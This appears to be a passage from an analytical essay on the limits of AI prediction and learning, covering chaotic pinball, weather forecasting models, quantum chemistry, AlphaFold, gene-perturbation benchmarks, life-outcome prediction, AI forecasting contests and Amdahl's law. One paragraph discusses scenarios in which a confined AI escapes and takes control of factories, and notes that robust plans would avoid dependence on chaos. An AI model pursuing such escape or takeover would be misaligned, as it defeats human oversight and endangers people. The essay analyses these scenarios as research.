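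Developers may also have trained newer models on similar games. Opus 5 came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. The Decoder describes a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on the genre, though his test cannot determine what data Anthropic used. A model trained that way would still learn new games quickly, but its speed would be weaker evidence of how quickly it could learn subjects for which nobody can produce thousands of practice problems.

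The games are also far more forgiving than most real environments. ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended, so one clean test can settle whether a rule holds, whereas a noisy environment would require repeated trials. Some games let the player undo a move, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that a player can restart a level at any time by using one action. An agent that ruins a level can therefore try the same level again, while an engineer who breaks a beam can't get the same beam back.

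## Where do known laws fail to give predictions?

An agent that has worked out the laws of its environment may still be unable to predict what will happen. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in its measurements grow until the forecast is useless. In other systems, prediction would take more calculation than any computer can do.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Jeffrey Heninger (2023) of the research group AI Impacts works out a simple case of chaos. He imagines three round disks of radius R standing in a triangle, a distance L apart. A ball rolls without friction, and the player tries to keep it bouncing between the disks. The law involves only school geometry, since the ball leaves each disk at the same angle at which it arrived.

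Suppose the ball arrives a small distance d to one side of where the player expected. Because the disk is curved, the surface there is tilted at least d/R from the expected angle. The bounce doubles this difference, so the ball's direction is off by at least 2d/R. After travelling the distance L to the next disk, the ball is at least 2Ld/R off course. With R = 2 centimetres and L = 5 centimetres, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5.

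An error the size of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) therefore grows to 2.4 centimetres (5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres) after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit or miss the next disk.

| Bounces before the error reaches 2.4 cm | Largest error allowed at the start | Comparable size |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 millimetres | a fine hair |
| 8 | 60 nanometres | a small virus |
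| 12 | 0.1 nanometres | an atom |
| 16 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ metres | 100 protons side by side |
| 24 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres | a few thousandths of a proton's radius or less |

Predicting each further bounce requires five times the precision, so the number of predictable bounces grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Measuring the ball a million times more accurately adds fewer than nine bounces. Each further bounce requires log₂ 5, or about 2.3, more bits of information about where the ball started.

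Quantum mechanics allows a whole ball to be placed more precisely than the width of an atom, which Heninger gives as the limit. The uncertainty principle restricts how well anyone can fix position and velocity together, but it restricts heavier objects less. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, it allows an error as small as roughly 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, which is precise enough to predict about 22 bounces. Heat makes the atoms in the disks jiggle by far more than that, so 12 bounces is still a reasonable practical ceiling. The number of predictable bounces grows with the logarithm of the precision, so being 17 million times more precise adds only ten bounces.

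### Avoiding chaos and correcting for it

Some people are nevertheless much better at pinball than others. Heninger observes that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. This keeps the ball out of the part of the table where they cannot predict its path.

An AI could plan in the same way. In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Heninger and Aysja Johnson discuss stories in which a confined AI makes a remark that slightly changes the listener's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends with the AI controlling deadly factories. They consider such plans ridiculous because somewhere along the chain the outcome will depend on something chaotic. This is a convincing objection to plans that need a long series of exact predictions, but a weak objection to plans that work however the small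 details turn out. Heninger and Johnson expect any intelligent planner to prefer the second kind.

Avoiding plans that depend on predicting chaotic systems restricts what a planner can achieve. An engineer can design a bridge to survive any likely storm without knowing when storms will come, but no such design can replace a forecast in a plan that needs a storm on a particular day next year.

An agent can also correct errors as they appear. When a one-metre pole with a weight at the top is balanced on a moving cart, any tilt grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.32 seconds. Over ten seconds, an error in measuring the tilt would grow by a factor of about 40 trillion. But a controller that checks the pole 100 times a second only needs to predict the next hundredth of a second, during which the error grows by 3 per cent.

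With feedback, a pinball player can gather information during the game instead of needing it all at the start. To predict 12 bounces, the player needs about 28 bits of information about the ball's position before launching it. A player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would still need at least 2.3 bits per bounce, but would never need to know its position with atomic precision. Control engineers call the general version of this rule the data-rate theorem.

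To use feedback, an agent must be able to measure the system and push it hard enough to correct errors before they grow too large. A pinball player cannot touch the ball while it is between the disks. AI Impacts gives cloud seeding, adjusted daily, as a way to partly control the weather, but cloud seeding falls far short of steering a hurricane. An AI would also need sensors and machinery in place throughout, so feedback is of little use in a plan that depends on sending instructions once and having everything work without further contact.

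Chaos limits how much better than people an AI could become at some tasks. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones, so people assisted by narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligence. Heninger and Johnson doubt this because people are bad at many tasks where chaos does not prevent prediction, and because good rules of thumb for a chaotic system are hard to find.

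### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

On the pinball table, errors grow by a similar factor at every bounce, so better measurements always extend the prediction a little. Better measurements may help less with the atmosphere. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that small errors in the weather grow faster than large ones, because small patterns change faster. An error in one cloud soon affects the clouds around it, then the storm they belong to, and eventually the weather of the whole planet.

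Weather forecasts could have a fixed time limit however small the initial error, because errors at smaller scales spread faster. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from half the size of the largest weather patterns to their full size. Each earlier doubling in size takes 63 per cent as long as the one after it, a ratio that follows from a standard theory of turbulence. Shrinking the initial error to half that starting size adds 3.1 days to the forecast, and halving it again adds 2.0. Even with endless halving, the total would never exceed about 13.5 days. Meteorologists often reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this kind of limit.

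The usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted is about two weeks. It goes back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, which found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. More detailed simulations have since put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

Selz and Craig (2023) tested whether an AI model had learned that tiny errors grow very fast at first. They used Pangu-Weather, a neural network trained on 39 years of weather records, and started five forecasts from conditions that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty in weather measurements. In ICON, a model that calculates the weather from physical equations, these differences grew extremely fast in the first few hours. In Pangu-Weather they grew slowly and steadily, as large errors do. After three days, the measure of spread in its winds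 was about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. If Pangu-Weather were right, better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

In *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig repeated the test on six AI models, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Simulations with ICON, a physics-based model, implied that forecasts have a limit of 12 to 13 days, depending on how much error a user will tolerate. One AI model, NeuralGCM, seemed to have a limit of about 17 days, but that limit came from rounding errors on graphics chips and disappeared when Selz and Craig used an ordinary processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) found that four models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts also reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly.

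### A month of weather from the right starting state

Some researchers think the AI models may be closer to the truth. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, to look for starting states that would have given much better forecasts. They ran a forecast from the recorded weather, compared it with what happened, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times.

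They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, and the error ten days ahead fell by 86 per cent on average. When they optimised 61 forecasts over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and detectable skill lasted 33. They suggest that errors in small patterns may affect large ones only weakly, in which case the two-week limit would not apply to large-scale weather.

The method uses the later weather to find the starting state, so these runs were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. The method could also be compensating for faults in GraphCast. Errors in GraphCast double about once a day, so a change too small to notice on the first day can redirect the forecast three weeks later. The longest runs needed 64-bit numbers because they required finer adjustments than 32-bit numbers allow.

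Vonich and Hakim checked this by giving the same starting states to Pangu-Weather. Its four-day forecast error fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Some of the adjustments therefore seem to have corrected real mistakes in the weather records, while others probably helped only GraphCast. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the method because Pangu-Weather could use only part of each optimised state. Selz and Craig still trust physics-based models more on this question. The experiment shows that GraphCast can follow a month of real weather from a suitable starting point, but not that anyone could find that point by measuring the atmosphere beforehand.

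### Better forecasts from less detail

Selz and Craig say the butterfly effect would become the main obstacle to everyday weather forecasting only once forecasters had cut the errors in their starting conditions to between 10 and 20 per cent of the present level. Until then, a model that doesn't reproduce the effect can still forecast well.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing AI forecasts alongside its physics-based ones in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AI system's errors are 5 to 15 per cent lower for most variables up to 15 days ahead. For rain, this gives up to one extra day of warning. The system predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones better but tends to underestimate their strength. In ECMWF slides, Haiden (2026) reports that outside the tropics, from December to February, the system typically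 makes 10 to 20 per cent fewer large temperature errors five days ahead, though it is not always better over Europe.

The US weather agency NOAA also uses AI models. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that one of them needs only 0.3 per cent of the computing resources of its physics-based counterpart, and that the new models may extend the range of forecasts by up to 18 to 24 hours. These gains are valuable, but an extra day or so does not suggest that better learning has removed the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted.

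*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would take 10³⁰ years of records, whereas current networks learn from about 40. The earlier estimate assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day almost identical to today. A network can instead learn how weather patterns develop, and apply what it learns about storms in one region to storms in another. It also benefits from known physics, because physics-based models helped turn scattered measurements into the complete records it learns from.

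Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the networks also do well because their data leave out fine detail. They tested this on a simplified model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times more accurately than a network given everything. The second network reproduced something like the butterfly effect, so its errors grew much faster.

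Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. The version that advances 24 hours at a time has useful skill for 9.3 days, while the version that advances one hour at a time has useful skill for only 2.0 days. The hourly version takes 24 times as many steps, so it has more chances to make mistakes, but the experiment with the simplified atmosphere makes the missing-detail explanation more plausible.

These results support the reply that averages can be predictable even when individual paths are not. A network doesn't have to track each cloud if it can learn how clouds usually affect a storm. In December 2026, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) introduced experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Forecasts at that range usually give weekly averages and changes in the odds, not the weather on a particular afternoon.

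Averages help only an agent whose goal depends on them. Suppose one third of pinballs leave through each of the three gaps between the disks. Out of 10,000 independent balls, about 3,333 will leave through the first gap, with a standard deviation of about 47. Someone who has bet everything on one ball learns almost nothing from that average. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems the odds themselves can shift unpredictably.

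They apply similar reasoning to brains, where chaos among neurons can amplify errors in less than a second. A nearly perfect copy of a person's brain might therefore soon stop predicting what that person does. They think this makes copying a brain in software harder, but the copy could still be just as intelligent as the original, in the same way that a weather model that has diverged from the real weather can still produce realistic storms.

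### Short equations with expensive solutions

A forecaster cannot predict a chaotic system without measuring its starting state accurately enough. In chemistry, an agent can know exactly which atoms are present and where they are, and still be unable to calculate how they will behave.

Schrödinger's equation fits on one line and accounts for most of chemistry. Its solution, the wave function, gives a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. On a coarse grid of 10 by 10 by 10 points, one electron needs 1,000 numbers and two need a million. The ten electrons in a water molecule need 10³⁰. Electrons are interchangeable, which reduces this to about 3 × 10²³ if we ignore a property called spin, but that is still more than all the world's computers could store. Physicists call this difficulty the quantum many-body problem.

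In *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons* (2023), titotal, the physicist who examined the falling-apple claim, uses band gaps to illustrate the difficulty. A material's band gap is the energy an electron needs to move freely and carry a current. It determines, for example, which colours of light a solar cell can absorb.

Physicists usually estimate band gaps with density functional theory. It replaces the wave function with the density of electrons at each point, so a water molecule on the coarse grid needs only 1,000 numbers. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density in principle determines a system's lowest energy. But nobody knows the exact formula for part of that energy, so physicists approximate it. One popular approximation gives silicon a band gap of about 0.6 electronvolts, but the measured value is 1.1. It gives germanium almost no gap, although germanium is a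 semiconductor.

More accurate methods of simulating molecules take more computing time. The time for standard density functional theory grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling a molecule's size takes 8 times as long. For coupled cluster, which chemists often use as a reference for small molecules, the time grows as the seventh power, so doubling the size takes 128 times as long. titotal argues that an AI would face the same trade-off between accuracy and computing time, and could not replace experiments with simulation alone.

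A better reasoner might find a better approximation, but probably not a formula that is fast and exact in every case. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that such a formula would solve a class of problems that most computer scientists think even quantum computers cannot solve efficiently. But their proof concerns the hardest cases. Useful materials may be much easier, and the proof does not rule out shortcuts that work on most of the molecules an engineer cares about.

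### What learned approximations can do

Neural networks already supply some of these shortcuts. In 2025 Daniel Levine and colleagues released *Open Molecules 2025*, a collection of more than 100 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took billions of processor-hours. Networks trained on the collection can estimate energies and forces thousands of times faster than DFT, and their estimates closely match DFT's for molecules similar to those in the collection.

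A network trained on results from density functional theory (DFT) also learns their errors. *Matbench*, a set of tests that Alexander Dunn and colleagues published in 2020, includes about 106,000 band gaps calculated with DFT. Good networks predict these to within about 0.2 electronvolts on average, but the calculations use an approximation that gets silicon's band gap wrong by 0.5 electronvolts.

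More accurate training data can solve this problem for some properties. In 2025 Giulia Luise and colleagues at Microsoft described Skala, a network that supplies the unknown part of the DFT energy formula. They trained it on the energies of tens of thousands of small molecules, calculated with methods that need far more computing time than DFT. Skala predicted the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms with an average error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole, a common standard for predictions accurate enough to replace experiments. It took about as much computing time as the faster forms of DFT. This result does not extend to band gaps, or to the many catalysts and enzymes that contain metals such as iron.

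Both projects used a known law to produce their training data, much as AlphaZero used the rules of Go to produce its own games. An AI with enough computing power could do the same for many other molecules without a laboratory. It would have more trouble with materials whose electrons influence one another so strongly that even the computationally demanding methods become unreliable. High-temperature superconductors are an example. Physicists discovered them in 1986 and still do not agree on how they work. An AI might learn more about such a material by having someone make a sample and measure it.

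## How much of biology and human behaviour must be learned case by case?

An agent that can't calculate how something behaves can still measure it. It needs fewer measurements when each one helps it predict the next case. In biology and social life, it is often unclear how much one case will help with the next, because evolution and history have produced many particular facts, such as which genes affect which others or which families are in debt. These facts are consistent with the laws of physics, but no one can work them out from those laws in practice.

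Researchers can roughly judge how compressible a subject such as biology is by seeing what reduces prediction errors. If a better model makes fewer errors on the same data, the data contained a pattern that earlier models missed. If only more data helps, there are probably many separate things to learn. If neither helps, the outcome may depend on things nobody measured, or there may still be too little data to find the pattern.

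### Protein shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. Christian Anfinsen showed around 1960 that an unfolded enzyme could refold by itself, which implied that its amino acid sequence determined its shape. But physicists can't check every possible shape. If each of 300 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3³⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 10¹⁴³.

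Biologists therefore measured shapes one at a time, mostly by scattering X-rays from crystals. By 2020 they had deposited about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971. At a commonly estimated average of roughly $100,000 each, those structures cost about $17 billion to determine.

DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict shapes from this archive and from databases of protein sequences. John Jumper and colleagues described the second version in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). The program first finds related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often spoils the fit unless the other changes too, so positions that tend to change together are probably close together. One neural network uses these clues to estimate how all the positions relate,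 and a second turns the result into coordinates.

In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Its median error for the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. For the hardest proteins, its typical score rose from about 60 out of 100 in 2018 to 87 in 2020. The archive had grown only modestly in those two years, so most of the gain came from a better model, which captured more of a regularity in the archive than decades of earlier work had.

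Learning how proteins fold may not require the whole archive of known structures. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as OpenFold and reported in 2024 that training it on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual set, brought it close to the accuracy it reached with the full set. This supports people who expected a good enough learner to be able to predict protein folding, as Yudkowsky did in his intelligence explosion scenario.

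AlphaFold 2 still relies on many specific examples when it makes a prediction. Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy dropped sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences, and improved little beyond about 100. Each related sequence is a variant that worked well enough for some organism to survive, so evolution had already done much of the testing. Other programs predict shapes without looking up related sequences, but they have usually been trained on millions of sequences.

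AlphaFold is also less reliable on questions for which the archive has few examples. Some proteins switch between two shapes. Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues reported in 2024 that AlphaFold found both for about a third of those probably in its training data, but for only one of seven that were not. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested newer programs that predict how small molecules, such as drugs, attach to proteins, and found that accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the training examples. Protein shapes are much more compressible than one might guess from a list of 170,000 measurements, but what people learn about one kind of question doesn't automatically apply to another.

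### How cells respond to gene changes

Knowing the shapes of a cell's proteins is not enough to predict what the cell will do when someone switches a gene on or off. Several groups have tried to predict this with "foundation models", large networks trained on the gene activity of millions of cells. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five such models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods.

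Their first test used cells from a human cancer line in which experimenters had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single changes and 62 of the pairs, then predicted the activity of the 1,000 most active genes for the other 62 pairs. The crude method added up the effects of the two single changes on a logarithmic scale. If one change doubles the activity of a third gene and another triples it, this method predicts that both together will multiply it by six. All seven models made substantially larger errors than this method, which used no data on pairs.

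The additive method can't predict cases where two changes together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 such cases among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, about 4 per cent. None of the models identified them better than a method that always predicts no change. For most genes, three of the models gave the same prediction whichever genes the experimenters had altered.

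The second test used single genes whose alteration was not in the models' training data. No deep model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even always predicting the average of the training results. To make sure they weren't misusing the models, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the developers to check their code. One group sent a correction, but it made that group's model perform worse.

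The success of simple addition is evidence of a regularity. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs. If effects mostly add up, an experimenter who measures 20,000 single changes can predict most of what the pairs do. The pairs whose effects don't add up are a small share of the results, but a drug developer may care most about them, and so far learners have found no short rule for predicting them.

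More data of the right kind did reduce errors. The best method in the second test was a linear model first trained on data from gene changes in another cell line, and it was most accurate for genes that behave similarly in both lines. Training first on data from millions of unaltered cells gave only a small benefit over using random numbers. As with the drug records, this may be because an atlas of cells records which genes tend to be active together, but not what happens when someone changes one of them.

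### Replies from virtual-cell researchers

The comparison used only four data sets, all from cancer cell lines, but other tests had similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found that a simple method did better than leading deep learning models. *Systema* found that averages performed about as well as three established models on ten data sets. Altered cells tend to differ from untreated ones in the same ways, so a model can score well by learning those shared differences without learning anything about the particular gene.

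Defenders of the deep models can reply that if the usual scores mostly reward that shared response, a model could capture something useful about particular genes without scoring much higher. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes newer benchmarks designed to find measures on which foundation models do better, and considers the question unsettled. It recommends choosing the measure to suit the intended use.

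Researchers who want to build a "virtual cell", a model that could replace many laboratory experiments, have responded by collecting data on more interventions. In 2025 the Arc Institute released State, a model trained on more than 100 million altered cells, and reported that it could distinguish the effects of different changes much better than earlier methods. But simple methods are improving too. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* covers an easier task, predicting how one group of cells will respond to a stimulus from the responses of other groups. On four data sets, a method without a neural network did as well as deep models or better.

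So far, adding data on interventions has reduced errors in this field more reliably than making models bigger. This could be because a cell's responses consist of many partly separate facts. It could also be because they follow a short set of rules that current networks are not good enough to find, as was true of proteins before AlphaFold. But AlphaFold had an archive covering much of the range of natural proteins, while experimenters have tried only a tiny share of possible gene changes, in a few kinds of cell.

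### Life outcomes

Matthew Salganik and colleagues measured how well anyone can predict the course of individual lives in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They used the Fragile Families study, which has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. For 4,242 families, researchers had recorded 12,942 variables between the child's birth and age nine.

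The organisers asked teams to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, or "grit", the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training. They gave teams the true outcomes for half the families and kept others back for the final test. In all, 160 teams submitted predictions, many using complex machine-learning methods.

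The organisers scored predictions by R², where predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

| Best R² | Reduction in typical error | Bits saved per family |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.16 |
| 0.9, for comparison | 68% | 1.66 |

*Calculated on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve.*

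Thousands of variables and years of interviews therefore shortened the description of a child's grades by about a sixth of a bit. A benchmark model did nearly as well as the best entries with only four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it. The size of the errors depended much more on the family being predicted than on the method used.

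Better models didn't help much here, but it is harder to say whether more data would have. The teams had about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables, so even a simple rule that gave each variable its own weight would have had more weights to estimate than families. The data could have contained a pattern involving several variables that no one could distinguish from coincidence.

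Germans Savcisens and colleagues used far more cases in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), drawing on Danish registers of about six million people. On the measure they used, their transformer was about 11 per cent better than the next best method at predicting which adults would die within four years. More data and a better model seem to help somewhat, though death is a different outcome from school grades, and serious illness often makes it easier to foresee.

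Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the Fragile Families households to find out why the predictions had failed. They concluded in 2024 that we should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large data sets. The survey had not recorded some of what shaped these lives, and some of it happened after the interviews used to make the predictions. The outcomes may therefore follow regularities that no learner could use, because it would lack the initial conditions.

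### Forecasting world events

World events also depend on the decisions of individual people, but forecasters predict these events much better than the Fragile Families results might suggest. They can choose questions whose answers depend on institutions and trends, read the news up to the day of the forecast, and revise their forecasts as often as they like.

Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, said in February that people still forecast better than AI systems. It projected that AI might pass its general community by April and its paid professionals by mid-2027. In September an AI won the company's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions covered topics such as the price of oil, restrictions on data centres and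 the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Entrants earned the most points by staying closest to the right answer for the longest time.

Jeffrey Liang built the winning system alone, in less than 150 hours and for about $2,000. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. But the cup doesn't necessarily attract the world's best human forecasters, and its questions cover only about four months.

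A more careful comparison is between a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, and ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' scores relative to the professionals, where zero means that both did equally well.

| Period | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
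| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance. Professionals still took the top four individual places, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so the result holds for good systems rather than typical ones. In July the Forecasting Research Institute had also found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled people on its own benchmark. De Neufville (2026) reports this finding in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. A year earlier, he had written that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks it is close, though he works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

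Better systems have clearly reduced the errors, since the bots closed almost the whole gap with the professionals within a year. But two seasons with a gap near zero don't show whether the bots can improve much further. If they soon pull well ahead of the professionals, people must have been missing regularities in the news. If they stay level for years while improving at everything else, both may be close to the limit of what the available information can reveal.

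### Is there much room above human experts?

Sotala considered this question in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, before language models could forecast. He attributes to Anderson and Lawrence the view that the complexity of the environment limits how useful intelligence can be. On that view, a forecaster who looks further ahead must consider exponentially more possibilities, and small errors add up, much as chaos limits prediction in pinball. Beyond some point, even an enormous increase in intelligence would therefore add very little foresight.

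Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think humans are close to them. The birth canal restricts the size of our brains, and the energy neurons use restricts their number. It would be a strange coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level these constraints allow.

His main evidence comes from a project in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock had volunteers forecast events such as whether Greece would leave the EU. In the first year the best of them, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25 and the others scored 0.37, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would score 0.5. By the end of the second year the superforecasters' score was 0.07. A forecaster who always gave the actual outcome a probability of 57 per cent would score 0.37, while 65 per cent would give 0.25 and 81 per cent would give 0.07. The questions changed between years, so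 some of the superforecasters' improvement may not reflect greater skill.

Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the other volunteers were 100 days ahead. (The Hindustan Times compares 300 days with 60.) If the number of possibilities grew exponentially and forecasters had to consider them all, someone who weighed 100 possibilities to look 100 days ahead would have had to weigh a million to look 300 days ahead. But some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions at once, so Sotala thinks they can't have considered vastly more factors than anyone else.

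Sotala finds something similar in a case described by the psychologist Gary Klein. A professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism by reasoning about inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less skilled experts considered only the first two and relied mostly on their political leanings. The professor's main mistake was to believe the government's claims about how ruthlessly it would close unproductive plants. According to Klein, people can usually keep only about three such factors in mind, and Sotala expects that an AI could handle many more.

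These examples are good evidence against the simplest version of the exponential argument. A few well-chosen variables can predict a lot, as we would expect if the world is compressible. But the examples only show how much better the best forecasters are than ordinary ones, which leaves open how far an AI could surpass the best. Sotala himself cites Tetlock's finding that accuracy falls towards chance for political events three to five years away. An AI might extend that horizon by a year or two and still be unable to plan a decade of politics.

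Sotala replies that how predictable a subject is depends partly on who is predicting. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory. He suggests that individual behaviour could become more predictable in the same way, and notes that software can infer people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends can. The Fragile Families results, which came later, count against extending this very far. Personality is fairly stable and already affects what someone likes, whereas an eviction six years from now may depend on a landlord the family hasn't met yet.

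### Facts that someone has already written down

An AI doesn't have to rediscover facts that people have already recorded, even if a subject consists of many separate facts. Hanson's view that useful knowledge comes in many small pieces is therefore compatible with fast learning if most of those pieces are written down. Reading a fact takes as many bits as observing it, but the reader doesn't have to run the experiment. The Protein Data Bank, for example, took half a century to build, but anyone with a good internet connection can now download it within days.

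Sotala uses this point to answer the objection that an AI would have to learn slowly by interacting with the world. Chess players improve by predicting a grandmaster's next move and then checking it. An AI could do the same with recorded conversations on video sites, forums and mailing lists. These records would correct its mistakes about people, whereas a simulation built from its existing beliefs would repeat them. The AI therefore couldn't just simulate people the way a Go program can simulate games.

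Forecasting companies already use past events to improve their systems. They give a system only the information that was available before an event, compare its forecast with what happened, then change the system and run it again. A person who knows the outcome can't forget it and try again. Sotala, drawing on research into expertise, blames the poor record of some professions partly on a lack of feedback. Weather forecasters learn within a day whether they were right, but intelligence analysts may never find out. If poor feedback is the main reason people do badly in such fields, an AI that can replay thousands of past cases might find regularities that people have missed.

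But a learner can't experiment on recorded events, each of which happened only one way. Sotala repeats an example from Daniel Kahneman and Klein, who ask how the twentieth century would have gone if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female. Historical records don't contain the answer, and an AI trying to change events rather than just forecast them will often need answers of this kind.

The records are also uneven, with a huge literature on what individual genes do but few results on how pairs of genes interact. Some methods already use the literature on individual genes. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* includes in its comparisons a method that uses ChatGPT to help turn written descriptions of genes into numbers. GEARS, one of the models that failed to beat simple averages in the 2025 comparison, relies on a public catalogue of gene functions. Current models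 may use such knowledge badly, and a much more capable AI might infer more from the same papers. But the data set behind the test of gene pairs covered only 124 of the 200 million possible pairs, in one type of cancer cell. Most of the other pairs have no result to look up, so an AI would have to find a rule that predicts the surprises or have someone do the experiments.

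## How much would cheap learning speed up an intelligence explosion?

The speed of an intelligence explosion depends partly on how much of the work consists of waiting for experimental results. Even an AI that needs few observations may progress slowly if each one takes months.

### Work that cannot be hurried

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law for this kind of question. If a share f of a project's time cannot be shortened, and the rest of the work goes s times faster, the whole project goes

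1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times faster. However large s becomes, the speed-up never exceeds 1/f. With f at 20 per cent, doing everything else ten times faster speeds the project up 3.6 times, doing it 1,000 times faster gives 4.98, and the limit is 5.

In his reply to Chollet, which MIRI published, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same. He guessed that progress might then be 50 times faster, which implies that f, the share of time spent on computing, is about 1.9 per cent. He also guessed that giving ordinary researchers computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress by at most a factor of 5. If the true figure were close to 5, computing would take up about 80 per cent of their time, so the two guesses would be consistent only if researchers worked differently once their brains sped up. Yudkowsky did expect the faster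 researchers to choose smaller experiments that finished sooner.

Needing fewer experiments also reduces f. Suppose people spend 80 weeks of a 100-week project thinking, programming and analysing data, and the other 20 waiting for ten two-week experiments run one after another.

| Experiments needed | Weeks of waiting | Speed-up if other work is 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten lasting 2 weeks | 20 | 4.8 | 5 |
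| Four lasting 2 weeks | 8 | 11 | 12.5 |
| One lasting 2 weeks | 2 | 36 | 50 |
| One lasting 20 weeks | 20 | 4.8 | 5 |

An AI that learned enough from the first of ten short experiments to skip the other nine would raise the limit tenfold. It could also run all ten at once if none depended on another's result. Neither method helps if the project needs a single 20-week experiment.

Many medical trials take a fixed amount of time. A trial that compares five-year survival lasts five years, whether it enrols 100 patients or 10,000. Researchers can finish sooner by measuring something that changes quickly and predicts survival, but then they rely on a regularity that may not hold. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these often precede sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial reported in 1989 that patients taking two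 of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients taking a placebo.

### Do small training runs predict large ones?

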